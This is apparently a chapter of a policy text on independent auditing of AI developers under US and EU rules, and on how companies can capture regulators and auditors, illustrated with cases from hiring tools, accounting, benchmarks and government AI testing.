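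Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also cover an IVO that had been careless. Under such a rule, the women with faulty breast implants could not have sued TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, for carelessness. The bill relies on licensing instead of lawsuits. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, provided the department revokes licences when it should. A cap on damages, rather than immunity, might have kept more of the pressure that lawsuits provide.

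### Assessors inside the companies

The companies can hire auditors without waiting for Congress or for 2028. Developers that joined the White House's Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026 have until 31 December to do so. The commitment is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks a public promise but no audit law. Outsiders will easily be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. They will learn much more if they can see the contracts, which will determine what the auditor may examine and publish.

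Two developers have already given outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

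OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement seems to give METR more freedom to look around. An assessor with access like an employee's might find a problem that nobody had asked about and that an assessor with an agreed scope could miss. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations, so one may notice what another has missed. The effect of the redaction rules will depend on who decides what is "narrow" or "confidential". An assessor that hopes to renew its agreement may also find it hard to refuse a request to delay publication.

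Both arrangements go further than Illinois law in some respects. The assessors work inside the company now, and METR's staff at Anthropic can presumably see more than documents. Companies have good reason to invite them, because an outsider may find a fault before it harms somebody, and customers have more reason to trust a favourable report that the developer did not write. A careful developer might also want a law that makes its rivals pay for the same scrutiny.

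Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The two groups may well do similar work, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and the government they work for can demand records and order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic could presumably end METR's access, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Bank examiners' reports are usually confidential, though, so the public may learn more from METR.

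### The European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers can meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and Meta refused when the code came out, but developers that do not sign must still find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that could pose the most serious risks. They can skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early and properly for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

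After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its visible reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards, because a tester who sees only refusals can't tell what the model could do for someone who got past them. The company also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days, which is a firmer limit than a right to "request" delays. These protections resemble the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

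The code is backed by much stronger powers than the Illinois law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But the developer usually picks the external evaluators and, within the limits of the Act, decides how much risk is acceptable.

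### Strict enough, and with enough auditors?

Critics of self-set standards have the stronger argument about Illinois. An auditor can confirm that a company passed a test it wrote itself without making the public any safer. The developers' best reply is that nobody else knows enough to write the test yet, and that a premature standard could make companies spend their time on the wrong dangers. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed outsider, called an IVO, judge whether a company's framework is adequate. An IVO has less to gain from a quick release, but IVOs with different methods could reach different verdicts on similar safeguards. To limit this, the Commerce Department would have to compare their methods and publish minimum requirements, as the bill intends.

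It is harder to tell whether there are enough good auditors. Lawmakers evidently have doubts, because they have planned for a shortage. The EU code excuses developers that cannot find an evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised work, and would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the number of IVOs and whether they could meet demand. California has given itself until 2029 to open its register.

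METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a method that missed something at one company could miss it at the other. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake when the Illinois audits begin, it will not be able to hire Goodfire as its auditor. OpenAI could, but might not want a firm part-owned by its main rival to read its unpublished safety records. A few more investments like this would leave very few experts whom every developer could use.

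The large accounting firms could supply more staff, as they have for Europe's platform audits. They know how to check whether a company followed its procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. But they would need to hire or borrow people who can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. Most of those people work for the developers, at a few non-profits or in government. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels takes months, so a team could probably do only a few each year.

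A shortage of auditors is a good reason to start with the largest companies and to train auditors before the deadlines arrive. It is a weaker reason to delay the requirement, because few people will start an audit firm before anyone has to buy an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need an IVO's assessment until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, so an administration that disliked the assessments could delay them indefinitely by never licensing one.

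## How do organisations capture the checks on them?

Refusing to license auditors is one way to weaken a check without openly defying it. Companies can also help write the rules, choose the auditor's questions, or hire the official who would have enforced the rules. Capture happens when such efforts succeed and the check comes to serve the organisation it was meant to check. Many people use the word more loosely, for almost any official decision that a company likes.

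### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, are stricter. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They wrote about government regulators, but their test also works for auditors and other checkers. Someone who alleges capture has to:

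- say what the public interest requires, precisely enough that others could show the claim to be wrong
- show that the rule, or its enforcement, moved away from this and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted to bring about the move, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most allegations of capture fail on the last point. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created America's first federal railway regulator, because the regulator would come to share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, shows only that Olney expected capture to happen.

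Suppose a city drafts a rule under which auditors of hiring tools must report how many men and women pass each employer's actual cut-off. The final version asks only how many score above the median, which can hide a large gap at the cut-off. The change is worse for rejected applicants and better for vendors. It would be capture if the vendors had lobbied for it to keep bad results out of the reports, and the city would otherwise have kept its draft. It would be legitimate expertise, even though the vendors gained, if their engineers had shown the city that employers change their cut-offs every week, so that a single figure would mean little. The cause could also be incompetence, if nobody at the city understood the difference, or a lack of money to collect the cut-offs. An investigator should read the drafts and meeting records, and compare the city with one where vendors did not lobby. If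 the city was short of money, she should also ask why, because an industry can lobby for a small budget.

The test requires someone to be able to say what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one guide is the law as the legislature passed it. This works well when an agency ignores a clear statute, but it doesn't help when the industry shaped the statute.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose honest audits would prevent $10 million of harm a year in the city and cost $1 million. If vendors weaken the rule until audits prevent only $4 million of harm, the city is still $3 million better off than with no audits, so the capture is weak. In strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the check or replacing it completely. For example, the audits might prevent nothing and their certificates might persuade more employers to buy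 bad tools.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who regulate AI in haste may expose the public to capture, because they must rely on the dominant companies for expertise. This is a fair warning about bad rules, but it is a weak argument against regulating at all, because an industry can also use its influence to block or weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

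They accept that requiring proof of intent will make them miss some real cases. That standard seems right for an accusation, but it would be too strict for designing a check. Banning audit fees that depend on the result, for example, doesn't require proof that an audit was crooked.

### Writing the rule and the standard

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as a way AI companies influence policy. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information, such as withholding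 details of a model's training, in nine.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although public debate about capture often focuses on rules that shut out smaller rivals.

These numbers are a rough guide to what informed people worry about. The researchers showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. An expert's mention of a channel also doesn't show that it changed a law. The experts disagreed about what regulation was for, naming 14 different goals.

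Some feared that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the starting point for regulation. Illinois has since required developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, which fits that fear. Companies may have influenced the law, or legislators may have had no better standard to copy. Only the drafting history could show which explanation is right.

Public comments on proposed rules are easier to study than private meetings. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to US federal agencies on 40 AI matters. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to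 the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. However, a company that can get a meeting with the regulator may not need to cite evidence in a public comment. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public discussion of AI, and breaches or disputed readings of existing law. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an executive's argument that regulation stifles innovation counts as action, but a critic would still need to show that it influenced a rule.

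Industry may have an even bigger advantage in technical standards, which turn a law's general words into specific requirements. Committees write these over several years, and large companies can best afford to send people. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies might be slowing this work on purpose. When the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, one of its reasons was that the standards were not ready. Standards for a new technology are hard to write, so the delay is not evidence of sabotage, but companies have a reason to delay standards when a law cannot take effect without them.

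### Choosing the auditor and the question

In 2021, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt at Oxford examined the EU's draft Digital Services Act, which planned for platforms to pay their own auditors. They argued in *Taming the Few* that a handful of giant platforms would dominate the market for these audits, and that auditors might become too dependent on them to be strict. Nobody had yet carried out such an audit, so they based their analysis on the bill and on experience in other industries. X has since replaced an auditor that criticised its handling of systemic risks with one that reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. That is the kind of outcome they feared, though it is only one case.

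A company that hires a strict auditor can still limit what she examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm to assess only some of its safeguards, including ones that the firm helped to design. The White House's Joint Commitment calls for independent assessments of developers but does not define independence or specify who may do the assessments, so this arrangement might count as independent. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but anyone can see the gap in the commitment.

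HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job interviews, claimed more for an audit than its scope supported. In 2019 a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's use of facial analysis on applicants. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments and that an audit by Cathy O'Neil's firm had found that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that the audit was much narrower than HireVue's claim. It covered ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had attacked.

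In HireVue's defence, no law required it to commission an audit. It said it had dropped facial analysis because this added little to its predictions. The auditors also reportedly found things to improve. For example, minority applicants were more likely to give very short answers such as "I don't know", which led the system to send their interviews to a human reviewer.

HireVue's announcement invited people to apply the auditors' findings to products the auditors had not examined, though nobody has shown that HireVue influenced the findings themselves. This is audit washing, the use of an audit to lend credibility to a system it did not adequately examine, and it can happen even when the auditor is honest. Auditors can protect themselves with a contract that lets them publish their own summary and correct the client in public.

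Pymetrics, which screened applicants with simple computer games, was more open. It paid Northeastern University $104,465 for an audit by a team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson. The team could examine the company's source code and had the right to publish what it found. It concluded in a 2021 paper that the software, as Pymetrics claimed, tested each hiring model against the four-fifths guideline before an employer could use it. The team did not examine whether people who did well at the games would do well at the job.

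Critics objected to the payment and the narrow question. Several Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, also co-wrote the paper. The auditors' defence was that they had answered a limited question rigorously and disclosed the arrangement. This defends the paper well, because readers can see who paid, what the team tested and what it left out. It is a weaker defence of the product, because a useless tool that picked applicants at random would usually satisfy the four-fifths guideline in a large enough group.

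### Producing the records and editing the report

An auditor who sets her own questions still depends on records that the organisation made. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) studies how the duty to keep records changes the work they describe. The title uses "capture" in the sense of a 1993 article by Philip Agre, who meant reorganising work so that computers can track it, which need not involve any attempt to control an overseer. But records that reshape the work can also limit what an overseer sees.

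Suppose the hospital must log how its recruiters review the applications its tool rejects. Someone decides which parts of the review matter, turns them into boxes on a form, and trains the recruiters to fill them in. If the form records only whether a recruiter opened the application, recruiters will learn that opening it is enough. The log may then show that they reviewed every application. An auditor cannot tell from the log how often a recruiter thought the tool was wrong but did nothing, because the form has no box for that.

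Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and many of them saw improvements, such as more careful documentation. Twenty-three said employees had resisted the record-keeping or tried to evade it. One respondent described people making mass changes to information to meet performance targets, then reversing them after the audit.

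That is one anonymous account. The researchers recruited respondents online, and most had no more than five years' experience. Some of the "resistance" came from people who had trouble using the software. The survey is good evidence that such problems exist, but it can't reliably show how often they ruin an audit. Employees who protect their own targets would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test unless the company was using them to mislead its overseers. An auditor could catch this trick by asking for old backups from dates she chooses.

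The organisation may also control what outsiders read, as Illinois developers will when they redact their audit reports. In 2021 Facebook prepared a report on the most viewed content in the United States in the first quarter, but did not publish it. The most viewed link was a news story about a doctor who had died after a Covid vaccination. In August the company published the second-quarter report instead. Facebook released the first report after The New York Times revealed that it existed. A spokesman said the company had wanted to make some fixes to its system first. The second-quarter report alone would have given readers a misleading picture even if every figure in it was right.

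### Hiring the staff and funding the research

People who check an industry often work in it before or afterwards. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs known for criticising technology companies. After co-founding Mistral, the French AI company, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Such moves can also be useful, because a government that refused to hire anyone from industry would struggle to find inspectors who understood how companies train models.

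A case in American accounting comes much closer to proof of capture. In 2015 an employee of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, left to join KPMG and took confidential information about which of KPMG's audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG later obtained more of these plans from people at the board, and its staff used them to review and revise their work before the inspectors arrived. The firm admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Investigators could show the intent, the action and the effect on the inspections, which outsiders can rarely do.

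Funding research is a slower form of capture. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that companies can support academics who already agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. The academics can all be sincere, but the views that suit the companies still get more staff, computing power and conference invitations. Another expert recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with the AI lab DeepMind, and a large percentage had. This is only an anecdote, and former employees can be well-informed critics.

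The evidence is better in medicine, where a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The sponsored studies' methods were mostly no worse by the usual measures. Companies may have chosen easier comparisons or published their successes more readily, so an expert who checked each study for mistakes might have missed the pattern.

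In AI, the dispute over FrontierMath showed how a funder's secrecy can damage trust in a test. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published this set of difficult mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the work. OpenAI also owned the roughly 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

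Epoch apologised and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the o3 announcement. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a further set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine but would not vouch for it until Epoch had done its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had announced a different version of the model, and may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so this result is not evidence of cheating.

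No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or influenced their content, so the case does not meet the test for capture. But people who read the December announcement had good reason to think the benchmark was independent of OpenAI, and they could not allow for a conflict of interest they did not know about. Epoch could have avoided most of this problem by refusing to sign a contract that kept its funder secret.

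### Deciding whether to enforce

A company's own procedures can influence enforcement even if it never lobbies anyone. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in discrimination law. US statutes banned discrimination but gave little detail on what a fair employer should do, so companies set up equal-opportunity policies, grievance procedures and training. Personnel managers and lawyers came to see these measures as good practice. Judges then began to treat them as signs that an employer had obeyed the law.

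In 2011 Edelman and four co-authors published a study of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, in which a judge treated the existence of an anti-discrimination procedure as evidence that the employer had complied with the law, without properly examining whether the procedure worked. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and no direct evidence of discrimination.

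The researchers read only court opinions, so they could not tell which employers had discriminated. Many employers presumably created their procedures in good faith, with no plan to influence judges. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, but the effect on a plaintiff could be the same. If the payroll applicant sued, the hospital could produce its AI policy, the log of its recruiters' reviews and a certificate for the tool. California's law makes an audit relevant to a claim but not conclusive, and a busy judge might still give it too much weight. The applicant's lawyer should ask how many rejections the recruiters had ever reversed.

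Agencies can fail to enforce a rule for reasons other than capture. New York City's weak enforcement of its law on hiring tools looks more like the result of poor training and organisation, since nobody has shown that employers caused it.

### When the government takes control

Carpenter and Moss concentrate on industry, but accept that other interests, such as unions and activists, can capture a regulator. Politicians can also take control of a check, and may do so legally. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. The draft Great American AI Act proposed that the unit, then called CAISI, should approve auditors. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's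 senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported a claim by two unnamed former officials that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

A White House official justified the October plan by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre for the November story.

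The public has an interest in honest test results that neither companies nor politicians can change. The centre has moved away from this in one respect by no longer publishing its safety reports. Congress was already asking about the change in August, so the October plan cannot have caused it. Earlier pressure is possible, since the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around April. The centre also has more ordinary problems. It fired one director within days of hiring him, lost the next after a few months, and has had only an acting director since. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is evidence against the simplest theory, that the companies wanted it silenced.

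It is reasonable to suspect capture, but nobody has proved it so far. The president already had authority over the centre through the Commerce Department, but an informal reporting line is still worse than a formal one because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. A legal duty to publish test results by a fixed date would make interference easier to notice, whichever office the staff report to.

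### Protecting each stage

The table lists safeguards beside the stages they protect, but it leaves out who pays the auditor, which had a large effect in the Gujarat experiment.

| Stage | How an organisation can gain control | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Private meetings before the first draft | A seat for public-interest groups, and published records of meetings |
| Setting the standard | Filling the committee, or slowing it | Funded places for outsiders, and a fallback rule if the standard is late |
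| Choosing the auditor | Picking a lenient one | An overseer that inspects auditors' work |
| Narrowing the scope | Leaving out the risky product | A minimum scope in law, and a list of exclusions in the report |
| Producing the records | Recording only what looks good | Whistleblower protection, and surprise requests for old copies |
| Editing the report | Redactions and selective release | Compulsory publication, with a full copy for the regulator |
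| Hiring the staff | Offering jobs to the people who check | Waiting periods and public registers of job moves |
| Funding the research | Choosing whom to support, and on what terms | Immediate disclosure, and a right to publish |
| Deciding on enforcement | Pressure on officials, or procedures that exist on paper | Another forum that can act if the first does not |

The idea of a seat for public-interest groups comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They proposed that such a group should see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and be able to sue under the same law as the regulator. A company would then have to win over both the group and the regulator. Because companies might try to do so, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the seat. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought access mattered most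 before anyone had drafted a law, because the first draft determines so much of what follows.

Their argument was mostly theoretical, but American coal mines offer some related evidence. Miners there can choose a representative to accompany government safety inspectors, and a union can make this right easier to use. The legal scholar Alison Morantz found that unionised underground mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries from 1993 to 2010 than similar non-union mines. Unions do many other things for safety, so representation at inspections may explain only part of the difference. Rejected job applicants would also be harder to represent than miners, because they don't know each other and often don't know that a tool rejected them.

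Studies of the American accounting board suggest that its inspections of audit firms improve financial audits. The leak to KPMG shows that such a board has to guard its own plans and staff. It could choose audits at random shortly before each inspection, so that there would be less to steal.

Whistleblowers have a strong record in exposing corporate fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. In health care, where a whistleblower could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. This difference is clearer evidence for rewarding whistleblowers than for protecting them alone. Of the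 whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. An engineer who saw someone alter records before an audit might reasonably want more than a promise that her employer would not retaliate.

Medicine again has some of the best evidence on compulsory disclosure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Only 2 of 25 did from 2000, when researchers began to register their main measure in a public database before the trial. Better treatment of the comparison groups may explain some of the drop, but registration also made it harder to search the results for a success and present it as the original aim. AI auditors could register their questions in the same way. HireVue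 would then have found it harder to present a narrow audit as a general one, because anyone could have looked up what the auditors had set out to examine.

The case for several competing checkers depends on who chooses between them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that private regulators should compete to oversee AI companies, while the government oversees the regulators. The government might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The paper accepts that regulators who sell their services to companies might help them cheat. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public body, but its model doesn't include capture.

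Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the credit rating agencies that rate those bonds. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained business, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Competition for clients had apparently made the agencies more lenient.

Several forums protect better against capture if the company cannot choose between them. In the fraud study, no single kind of watchdog uncovered as much as a fifth of the cases, so a company that had won over its regulator could still have been exposed by its employees, its auditors or the press. If the city in the earlier example stopped enforcing its rule on hiring tools, a rejected applicant could still go to a tribunal, and the vendor could not choose who heard her case.
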